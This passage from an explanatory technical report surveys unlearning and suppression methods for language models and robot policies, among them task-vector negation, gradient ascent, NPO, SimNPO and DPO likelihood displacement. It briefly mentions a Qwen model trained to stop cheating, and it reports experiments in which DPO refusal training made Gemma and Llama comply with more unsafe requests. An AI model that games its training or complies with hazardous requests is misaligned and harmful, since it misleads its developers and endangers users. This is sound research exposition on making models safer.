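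Negation eliminated a much larger share of toxic outputs in larger models: 83% in GPT-2 Large, 58% in GPT-2 Medium and 32% in GPT-2 Small. Three models are too few to show how the trend continues. The experiment also didn't test for overcorrection, for example by checking whether the edited model had started to avoid the groups of people that toxic comments often mention. And a low rate of toxic output doesn't prove that the cause is gone, as the earlier DPO example illustrates.

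### What else a robot forgets

In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested negation on robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their main model could perform ten simulated household tasks. For each task, they trained a specialist from a shared starting point and used its weight changes as the task vector. In one comparison, they used five methods to try to make the robot forget how to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and gave it 20 attempts at each of the ten tasks.

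Two of the methods, NegGrad+ and gradient difference, combine gradient ascent on the target task with ordinary training on the tasks the model should keep. Retraining, which means training a new model without the target task, gives the ideal result but requires the most compute.

| Method | Target successes | Average success on other tasks | Worst other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 20 of 20 | 93.3% | 85% |
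| Negation | 0 of 20 | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0 of 20 | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0 of 20 | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining | 0 of 20 | 95.6% | 85% |

All five methods completely removed the target task. Negation and gradient difference both did the most damage to the task of opening the top drawer and putting a bowl inside, where successes fell from 17 to 7. This task may simply be fragile, rather than vulnerable because it resembles the target, since a random change to the weights as large as the full task vector also cut its success rate from 95% to 40%. The retrained model succeeded at it 18 times, so a model can forget the target drawer task without forgetting this one.

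The comparison covers only one target, the one on which negation did best. In a wider test at λ = 1, Wang and colleagues subtracted each of the ten task vectors separately. Five targets were almost entirely removed while the robot kept some of its ability on the other tasks, three targets proved hard to remove, and in two cases the robot could no longer do any task. They then chose a suitable multiple of the vector for each of the first five targets and tested again from new starting positions. Success on all five targets stayed at 0%, but the share of performance the robot kept on the other tasks ranged from 78% when the target was the middle drawer to 4% when it was putting cream cheese in a bowl.

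If the main model's weights were just the starting weights plus ten separate task vectors, subtracting one vector at λ = 1 would remove that skill exactly. In practice, the right λ varied from task to task. For the middle drawer, λ = 0.5 left success at 60% on the target and 83% on three other tasks. At λ = 0.7 the target was at 0% and the others at 75%, but at λ = 1 the others fell to 38%. The skill of turning on the stove was unaffected at λ = 1 and nearly gone at 1.25. At λ = 1.5, all eight targets tested were at 0%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to general damage. Moving the weights far enough in almost any direction does harm. Even adding the middle drawer vector, which should have strengthened the skill, cut success to 50%.

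The skill was also easy to restore. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited robot opened the middle drawer in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the task still failed every time. By 500 steps, the second model had caught up. This is only one skill in one model, but it suggests that subtraction had blocked the skill without deleting its underlying components.

Results from robots may overstate the risk to a chatbot. Every movement a robot makes changes what its camera sees next, so a small error can grow until the whole attempt fails, whereas a chatbot can give a slightly worse answer without failing completely.

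### Repeated subtraction

A developer usually has more than one behavior to remove. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the vector for the middle drawer task and then a second one, for putting a wine bottle on the cabinet, success fell to 0% on all four tasks they tested. One of these, putting a bowl on the stove, was still at 100% after the first subtraction. The combined subtraction did this damage even though the task vectors were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011.

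Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues measured the same problem in language models in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2025). They had Phi-1.5, a small model, forget facts about invented authors in five rounds of four authors each. Their utility score, which combines several measures of how well the model still handles material it should keep, started at 0.524.

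| Method | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.483 | 0.387 | 0.296 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.477 | 0.349 | 0.081 |
| NPO with retain data | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.184 |
| Their modified negation | 0.513 | 0.463 | 0.453 |

Five rounds of plain negation reduced the model's utility by 43%. Part of this loss builds up because each round does some damage of its own. Wuerkaixi and colleagues also describe a cascade, in which forgetting one set of authors makes the model partly forget similar authors scheduled for later rounds. This is a problem for negation because it first trains a copy of the model on the material to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights, called the task vector. For a single token, the gradient on the correct answer's logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that answer.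 If earlier rounds have lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.4, the gradient rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The copy then changes more and the task vector grows, so the method subtracts more even though the model has less left to forget.

The modified version trains the copy toward softer targets when the model has already partly forgotten the material. Leaving out this change lowered the final utility from 0.453 to 0.335, a bigger drop than leaving out either of the other two changes. This result supports the explanation.

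Later subtractions can also undo earlier ones. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that image classifiers partly recovered forgotten classes after later forgetting requests. The edits can cancel because one request may require raising a weight that another requires lowering. The paper's method computes every task vector from the original model and keeps only its largest changes. For each weight, it then averages only the changes with the same sign as their sum. If three requests call for changes of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.6, the sum is positive, so the method discards the −0.6 and applies the average of the other two, +0.4, scaled by λ. A plain average would be only +0.07. The method kept accuracy on forgotten classes near zero. Starting from the original model each time should also avoid the cascade, because no request begins with a model that has already forgotten part of the material.

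### Why retain data can help

In plain negation, the behavior to be removed entirely determines the direction of the weight change. The developer can choose a smaller λ based on tests on other tasks, but this doesn't change the direction. The task vector contains every change that fine-tuning made, including changes to weights that other skills need.

Suppose a model has two weights, both equal to 2. The target skill depends on their sum, and another skill works only while the second weight stays near 2. Fine-tuning on the target raises both weights equally, so negation lowers both equally. Bringing the sum to 0 takes the weights to (0, 0), which ruins the other skill. The point (−2, 2) also brings the sum to 0 and leaves the other skill alone, but no multiple of the task vector leads there. Gradient difference can find it, because it minimizes

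*L*(retain) − *L*(forget)

where *L* is the model's prediction error on each set of data. Whenever a step toward forgetting starts to damage the retained skill, the first term rises and pushes the second weight back.

This probably explains why gradient difference preserved more of the robot's other skills than negation did. But retain data doesn't guarantee a better result, since NegGrad+ also used it and did worse than negation. In the experiment with invented authors, gradient ascent with retain data, which is essentially gradient difference, ended with barely a quarter of negation's utility. The model forgot far more than necessary, because the error on the forget set can grow without limit and eventually outweigh the retain term. Wuerkaixi and colleagues got the best result in that experiment by adding retain data to negation. They used the data to choose which weights the fine-tuning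 could change, and kept the bounded training that makes a task vector.

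## Lowering the probability of unwanted text

A developer can also train a model directly to give unwanted text a lower probability, without building a task vector first. Training minimizes a loss, a number that shrinks as the model gets closer to what the developer wants. Ordinary training minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct next token, so it raises *p*. Two simple losses lower the probability of an unwanted token instead:

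- Unlikelihood training minimizes −log(1 − *p*)
- Gradient ascent minimizes log *p*

Both losses fall as *p* falls, but their gradients with respect to the token's logit differ. Because *p* changes with the logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), the gradient is *p* for unlikelihood training and 1 − *p* for gradient ascent.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from unlikelihood training | Push from gradient ascent |
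|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Unlikelihood training pushes hardest against tokens with high probability, and the push weakens as their probability falls. With gradient ascent, the push is very weak when a token's probability is near one and grows to nearly full strength as the probability approaches zero.

### Unlikelihood training against repetition

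*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method to stop language models from repeating themselves. Models of that period often got stuck in a loop when they always chose the most probable next token. One model, continuing a list of the languages in a song, wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row.

The researchers trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and applied the loss in two ways. The token-level version penalizes every token that has already occurred in the passage, except the correct next one. The sequence-level version has the model write 100-token continuations and penalizes each token that belongs to a repeated phrase. This version took only 1,500 updates to an already trained model, and about half of those were ordinary training updates.

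| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.6 |
| Token-level | 28.3% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level | 13.7% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.7 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

The combined version cut repetition by 87% and raised perplexity by only 4%. The model still repeated itself more than people do, so it did not overcorrect on this measure. Crowdworkers preferred its continuations to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. The sequence-level version also reduced repetition in GPT-2, from 50.6% to 4.2%.

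Unlikelihood training suits repetition unusually well because a simple program can list the repeated tokens, and ordinary training on the correct next token runs alongside the penalty, so the model always has a replacement. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, point out that toxicity and bias are harder, because a classifier may score a whole passage without showing which tokens to penalize. They added reinforcement learning to reward whole passages for avoiding repetition. In a small GPT-2 model, this lowered repetition from 5.6% with unlikelihood training alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%, at about the same perplexity. They left toxicity for future work.

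Unlikelihood training is also weak against rare but serious text. If a dangerous token has a probability of 1%, the push on it is only 0.01, even though a model that writes it once in a hundred chances may be unacceptable.

### Why gradient ascent ends in gibberish

Gradient ascent works on rare tokens, but it keeps lowering their probability after they are rare enough. At a probability of one in a million, the model would almost never write the token, and lowering the probability further achieves nothing. The gradient on its logit still has a magnitude of 0.999999, so each step lowers the logit by about as much as the one before. Because the same weights produce all the model's text, each step also disturbs predictions unrelated to the target.

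Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general performance quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish. This is probably what happened to the GPT-2 model whose perplexity rose above 10¹⁰ and to the Qwen model that stopped cheating but could hardly answer a question. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give an example from a Llama 2 model after two epochs (passes through the forget set). Asked about an author's plans, it wrote, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". This happened even though the training penalized changes to the model's predictions on text it should keep.

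Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right moment is hard to find. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step and then quickly got worse. The best stopping point varied from case to case, and they found no pattern.

### Negative preference optimization

NPO fixes the push rather than the stopping time. It comes from DPO, which compares two answers to the same prompt. Let *r* be the current probability of an answer divided by its probability before the training began. At the start *r* = 1, and *r* = 0.01 means that the answer has become a hundred times less likely. Writing *r*₊ for the preferred answer's ratio and *r*₋ for the rejected one's, the DPO loss is

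*L*(DPO) = −(1/β) log σ(β log *r*₊ − β log *r*₋)

Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. NPO drops the preferred answer's term and doubles what remains:

*L*(NPO) = −(2/β) log σ(−β log *r*) = (2/β) log(1 + *r*^β)

Differentiating this with respect to log *r* gives

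*w* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β)

For gradient ascent, the same derivative is 1, because log *r* and log *p* differ only by a constant. So an NPO step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by *w*.

DPO's gradient contains a weight similar to NPO's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split this gradient into ordinary training on the preferred answer and gradient ascent on the rejected one, both multiplied by the same weight. In this report's notation, the weight is *r*₋^β / (*r*₊^β + *r*₋^β). Setting *r*₊ to 1 and doubling the result gives NPO's weight.

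| Ratio *r* | Weight for β = 1 | Weight for β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. Even with β = 0.1 it weakens enough to matter, because *r* applies to a whole answer. If each of 20 tokens becomes half as likely, *r* is already about one in a million. With β = 1, training would nearly stop at that point, although the model could still quite easily produce the answer. A small β compensates for the length of the answer, but as β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 everywhere and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

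Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier whose forget examples overlap very little, the distance gradient ascent moves the model grows in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO's weight slows this to logarithmic growth. For example, suppose each gradient ascent step lowers the natural logarithm of an answer's probability by 1. After 100 steps, it would fall by 100 with gradient ascent, but with NPO's weight on the same steps, it would fall by about 5 for β = 1 and about 29 for β = 0.1. NPO never stops completely, so it delays a collapse without ruling one out.

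### Forgetting fictitious authors

The standard test of these losses is TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. A model first learns about all 200 authors through fine-tuning, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. For comparison, researchers can also train the ideal result, a model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

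The measure of forgetting is based on a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several false answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer, adjusted for length. For a question about which genre an author called Carmen Montenegro writes in, the correct answer is historical fiction and a false one is romance. A model that has learned about the author has a low ratio. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the ideal model, and the p-value of this test is the forget quality. If it is above 0.05, the test does not clearly distinguish the two models.

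This design detects overcorrection as well as incomplete forgetting. A model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro would not give "historical fiction" an unusually low probability as an answer about her, so a model trained to make that answer especially unlikely will fail the test. Gradient ascent can therefore reach a good result and then overshoot it as training continues.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on real authors, facts about the world and the remaining invented authors. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary mean. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

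Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that also used retain data, and training the model to give answers like "I do not know the answer". None of these methods reached a forget quality of 0.05, even when the model had to forget only two authors. With larger forget sets, the models that forgot well became unusable. In one run with gradient difference, the damage was greatest on topics close to the forgotten authors. Answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors got somewhat worse, and answers about world facts hardly changed.

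NPO did much better in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B. When the model had to forget two authors, some of the older methods also passed 0.05, at least briefly. With 10 authors, only versions of NPO passed. With 20, NPO with retain data was the only method that passed while preserving most of the model's utility. The researchers scored each method at its best epoch, which should favor gradient ascent because its good results don't last. Unlucky timing is therefore unlikely to explain NPO's lead.

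They then went much further and asked the model to forget half of the authors. NPO with retain data at first reached a forget quality of only about 0.001. When they gave the retain data five times as much weight as the forget data, forget quality rose above 0.05 and utility stayed above 0.55. A weight of 12 gave a similar result for 90% of the authors. (For these larger tasks, they still measured forgetting on the standard 20 authors.)

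The "I don't know" baseline failed for both 10 and 20 authors, and models trained this way also tended to give "I don't know" responses to commonsense questions. A plausible reason for the poor forgetting scores is that raising the probability of "I don't know" lowers the probability of correct and false answers alike, so the ratio between them need not change. The model may still assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to a false one, even when it outputs neither.

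These results all concern facts, and Maini and colleagues deliberately left unwanted behaviors out of their benchmark, TOFU. Facts about one obscure author matter for only a few prompts, whereas flattery can appear in reply to almost anything. The TOFU results are therefore good evidence about how stable each loss is, but weaker evidence about which one would best remove flattery from a chatbot.

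### What NPO costs, and its successors

Estimates of how much NPO reduces model utility on TOFU vary widely. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports an average drop of 17% over the three standard tasks. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop of 86%, from 0.76 to 0.11, when forgetting 10 authors. These results may be compatible, because the first paper used the epoch with the best forget quality, while the second trained for ten epochs, apparently without retain data. NPO only delays a collapse, so the drop in utility depends heavily on how long training lasts and what else is in the loss function.

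The log(1 + *r*^β) term in NPO's loss approaches zero as *r* does, so *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) is wrong to argue that the loss grows without limit, like gradient ascent's. But the paper's measurements confirm that NPO can still do serious harm. NPO lowered a model's MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 43.7%, a loss of 44% of its margin over guessing. Gradient difference did only slightly worse, at 42.6%. Accuracy was 49.5% after SimNPO, a successor to NPO, and 57.5% after a method that redirects internal representations.

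SimNPO changes what the weight depends on. As *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) sets out, its loss is

*L*(SimNPO) = −(2/β) log σ(−β*a* − γ)

where *a* is the average log probability per token and γ is an adjustable margin. Averaging removes the effect of length, and the original model no longer appears in the formula. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the weight is 0.95 for an answer whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.9, and 0.18 for one whose tokens have a probability of 0.1. NPO would start both answers at a weight of 1. SimNPO therefore concentrates on text that the model really has memorized and spends less effort on text it was never likely to write.

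Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on TOFU and gave each 27 tuning trials. Their privacy score measures how hard it is to tell that the model once trained on the forgotten authors, and their overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. A selection of the results:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
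| Ideal model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The ideal model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because even a model that never saw an author can sometimes guess well. NPO (0.52) and gradient difference (0.97) overcorrected. Both made the correct answers less likely than they would be for a model that never learned them, and this unnatural avoidance is a clue that the model once knew them. SimNPO scored almost exactly the same as the ideal model. Training on "I don't know" answers left most of the knowledge intact, which fits the explanation about truth ratios.

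SimNPO ranks first only if overcorrection counts as a fault. Without the privacy score, the harmonic mean of the other two scores would be 0.87 for gradient difference, 0.68 for NPO and 0.48 for SimNPO, which reverses the order. Dorna and colleagues warn that different ranking schemes produce very different rankings. This evidence favors SimNPO for a developer who wants a model to behave as if it had never learned something, but a developer who only wants dangerous instructions to be as unlikely as possible may not mind overcorrection.

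### Penalties on harmless words

An answer that gives an author's place of birth contains one or two revealing words and many ordinary ones, such as "was born in". Gradient ascent and NPO make all of them less likely. Zhou and colleagues suspected that making the ordinary words less likely caused much of NPO's damage, so they had ChatGPT mark the revealing words and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, compared with 86% for plain NPO. The ordinary words had still become less likely, even though the loss no longer penalized them.

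Adding ordinary training on the harmless words slowed the decline considerably. The team's full method also replaces NPO's loss with one that acts on the revealing tokens' logits, because a token's probability can fall merely because other tokens' logits rise. The full method kept 70% of utility when forgetting 20 authors and had the best forget quality of the methods compared. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also found that scoring tokens worked significantly better than scoring whole sequences.

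Marking words works best when the unwanted content is in particular words, such as names and dates. It would be much harder for flattery or manipulation, where each word may be harmless by itself.

The same problem arises between whole tasks. Checking that a software patch works and exploiting the flaw it fixes require much of the same knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) addresses this with a bounded form of gradient ascent. If *E* is the prediction error on hazardous text, the loss is −*c* tanh(*E*/*c*), which cannot fall below −*c*. Its gradient is that of ordinary gradient ascent multiplied by 1 − tanh²(*E*/*c*), so it shrinks to 42% of the ordinary size when the error reaches *c* and to 7% at 2*c*.

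Ronchetti also confined the weight changes to directions that barely affect the model's activations on matched harmless questions. Accuracy on those questions stayed at 100% in both Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Compliance with hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9% in Qwen but only from 30.6% to 23.3% in Gemma, so protecting the harmless tasks evidently doesn't guarantee much forgetting. The confined edits lasted through all 100 steps of a test that retrained the model on hazardous text, whereas a model edited without the constraint regained half of its lost ability within 30 steps.

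### What retain data contributes

NPO can work with a forget set alone, but *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that researchers often add a retain loss to protect general knowledge. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference this makes on MUSE, a benchmark where a model must forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books. The scores below measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, for text it should forget and text it should keep.

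| Method | News: forget | News: keep | Books: forget | Books: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Ideal model | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain data | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| SimNPO with retain data | 53.0 | 45.8 | 1.6 | 52.7 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |

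Without retain data, models trained with NPO or SimNPO collapsed on these large forget sets, even though both losses are designed to limit how far training pushes the model. With retain data, they recovered most of their usefulness on the news task but forgot less than the ideal model. On the books task, the NPO model still forgot too much and lost most of what it should have kept. Retain data helps, but it doesn't ensure the right amount of forgetting.

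Retain data cannot make up for a bad loss on the forget data, as results for gradient difference show. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that replacing that method's gradient ascent term with a different loss largely preserved utility on TOFU's larger tasks.

Retain data can also improve the forgetting itself. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 in the task with 20 authors, both forget quality and utility rose. They suggest that the retain data preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent but incorrect answers, much as the ideal model does. At a weight of 5, utility was higher still but forget quality fell, possibly because the retain loss outweighed NPO.

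The choice of retain data can also determine what the model forgets. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) used NPO to make AI agents forget particular sequences of actions for completing a task. When the retain data came from other tasks, success on the target tasks fell from 91.5% to 1.2%, so the agents had lost the ability to do the tasks along with the unwanted way of doing them. When the retain data showed other ways to complete the same tasks, success was 87.9%. By the same logic, retain data for a model that flatters users should include praise that the user has earned, since unrelated text would do little to stop the training from suppressing all praise.

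## Where the suppressed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so training that makes one token less likely must make others more likely. Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify which ones. If a chatbot learns not to flatter, the freed probability could go to honest criticism, insults or gibberish, and the loss on the flattering text would be the same in each case. DPO includes a preferred response in its training data, but the freed probability doesn't always go to that response.

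### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a developer uses gradient ascent against the first. One step of size 1 lowers that reply's logit by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. It also raises the logits of the other two by their own probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Reply | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.44 |
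| Likelier alternative | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.44 |
| Less likely alternative | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.12 |

The probability of the more likely alternative grows by 47%, while that of the less likely one grows by only 20%. If the step had lowered the unwanted reply's probability to 0.44 by changing only that reply's logit, both alternatives' probabilities would have grown by 40%.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which probability taken from a suppressed output moves to the most likely alternative. A model can make a token less likely by lowering its logit or by raising the logits of other tokens, and raising the logit of the most likely one has the largest effect. Ren shows that in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the unwanted output always loses probability and the most likely alternative always gains it. Other outputs can gain or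 lose probability.

The side effects are worse when the unwanted reply is already rare. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the same step targets the third reply, the new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The step lowers the third reply's probability by less than one percentage point, but it more than halves the probability of the second reply, which was not a target. Gradient ascent also concentrates probability on the reply that was already dominant, whereas in the first example it spread probability more evenly among the replies.

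Unlikelihood training largely avoids this problem because it barely pushes against tokens that are already unlikely. NPO offers less protection because it starts at full strength even when the answer is already unlikely.

In chatbots, concentrated probability can show up as repetition. Ren gives an example of a model that, after preference training, thanked the user over and over in one reply for using it.

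### How both answers in a pair can lose

DPO seems to solve the problem because it pushes the preferred answer up while pushing the rejected one down. In Ren's simplified model, equal pushes at the same token position cancel the squeezing effect, because the preferred token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls by the same amount, and the other logits don't change.

In practice, the preferred answer often becomes less likely too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. If both start at −10, and training takes the preferred answer to −12 and the rejected one to −20, the gap grows from 0 to 8 and the loss falls, but the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely than before.

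Displacement is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that report it. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse answers. Even benign displacement may do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to lower performance on mathematics and reasoning.

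Ren gives two reasons why the squeezing effect doesn't cancel in real training. First, the preferred and rejected answers share a context only until they differ. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", the upward and downward pushes apply to different contexts from the third token on, so they cancel less. Second, small effects on unrelated answers add up over thousands of pairs. Training on a preferred answer mostly raises the probability of that answer and similar ones, but training against a rejected answer moves some probability toward whatever output was already most likely.

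To test this, Ren fine-tuned a model for ten epochs and then switched to DPO. Random text unrelated to the training pairs quickly became less likely, while a sequence built from the model's most likely token at each position became more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in Pythia-410M, a small research model, where text that was already improbable lost disproportionately more probability.

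Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, illustrated the problem with a small experiment. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model. They used five correct answers as the preferred set and five incorrect ones as the rejected set, and left the model's most likely output out of both. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the output they had left out.

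The gap between preferred and rejected answers can't show any of this. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO in models that process both images and text, using a score that is positive when an answer is likelier than before training. The scores of preferred answers rose, then fell back to about +2, while those of rejected answers fell to −25. This is a mild case, because the preferred answers were still slightly likelier than at the start, but nearly all of the 27-point gap came from suppressing the rejected ones. Other DPO-based methods in the same comparison ended with almost the same gap but quite different scores for the preferred answers. Developers therefore need to track the probability of the preferred answer itself.

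### Preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long answers or interactions between training examples. Razin and colleagues ruled these out as necessary causes by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement for the model to agree or disagree with. They first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

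| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
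| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word with a space in front. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning, so a developer who trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could get "Yes".

This happens because a model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its final activation with that token's output vector. A DPO step moves the activation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate measures how affirmative a word is. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), so training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the activation toward "Yes".

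| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.85 | −1 | 0.53 |
| Never | 0.05 | −2 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.10 | +1 | 0.46 |

"No" was 17 times as likely as "Never" before the step and is 46 times as likely afterwards, so DPO has done what its loss requires. But "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost. Subtracting one similar vector from another cancels what they have in common, which here includes most of what makes "No" negative. (The example changes only the activation. Real training also changes the output vectors and the layers below.)

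DPO guarantees only that a sufficiently small step won't shrink the ratio between the two probabilities. Their difference can still shrink. In this example it falls from 0.80 to 0.52, although Jian and colleagues state that a DPO step never shrinks it.

For longer answers, the activations matter as well as the output vectors. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar two answers look to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *S*₊ is the sum of the final-layer activations from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and *S*₋ is the same sum for the rejected answer, then

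CHES = ⟨*S*₊, *S*₋⟩ − ‖*S*₊‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. For example, with *S*₊ = (2, 0), a rejected answer with *S*₋ = (3, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2, so it is riskier than one with *S*₋ = (1, 3), which scores 2 − 4 = −2.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. In the groups with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only their last activations predicted displacement. So a developer can't reliably find the pairs that cause displacement by looking for similar wording.

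A long rejected answer gets a high score partly because of its length, since activations for different answers almost always have a positive dot product and a longer answer adds more of these positive terms. The researchers therefore used a length-adjusted score to filter data.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from an ordinary attempt to make chatbots safer. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. Each chatbot wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. One model then labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, another model chose the better one.

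After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so this is not the usual trade-off in which a model becomes less safe as it becomes more helpful.

The models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. The tie-breaking rule meant that DPO still had to prefer one refusal to the other, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and this moved probability from refusals to compliance. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two harmful answers, reduced the refusal rate. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores.

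The researchers compared three repairs. In the first, they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. In the second, they kept all the pairs and added a supervised loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. Both prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. In the third, they trained on human-labeled answers from a varied set of other models, which also avoided displacement.

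Training on only the filtered 5% of pairs raised the model's refusal rate above its starting level, so the filtered model wasn't safer merely because DPO had changed it less with so little data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. The experiment trained only on unsafe prompts, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was over-refusal.

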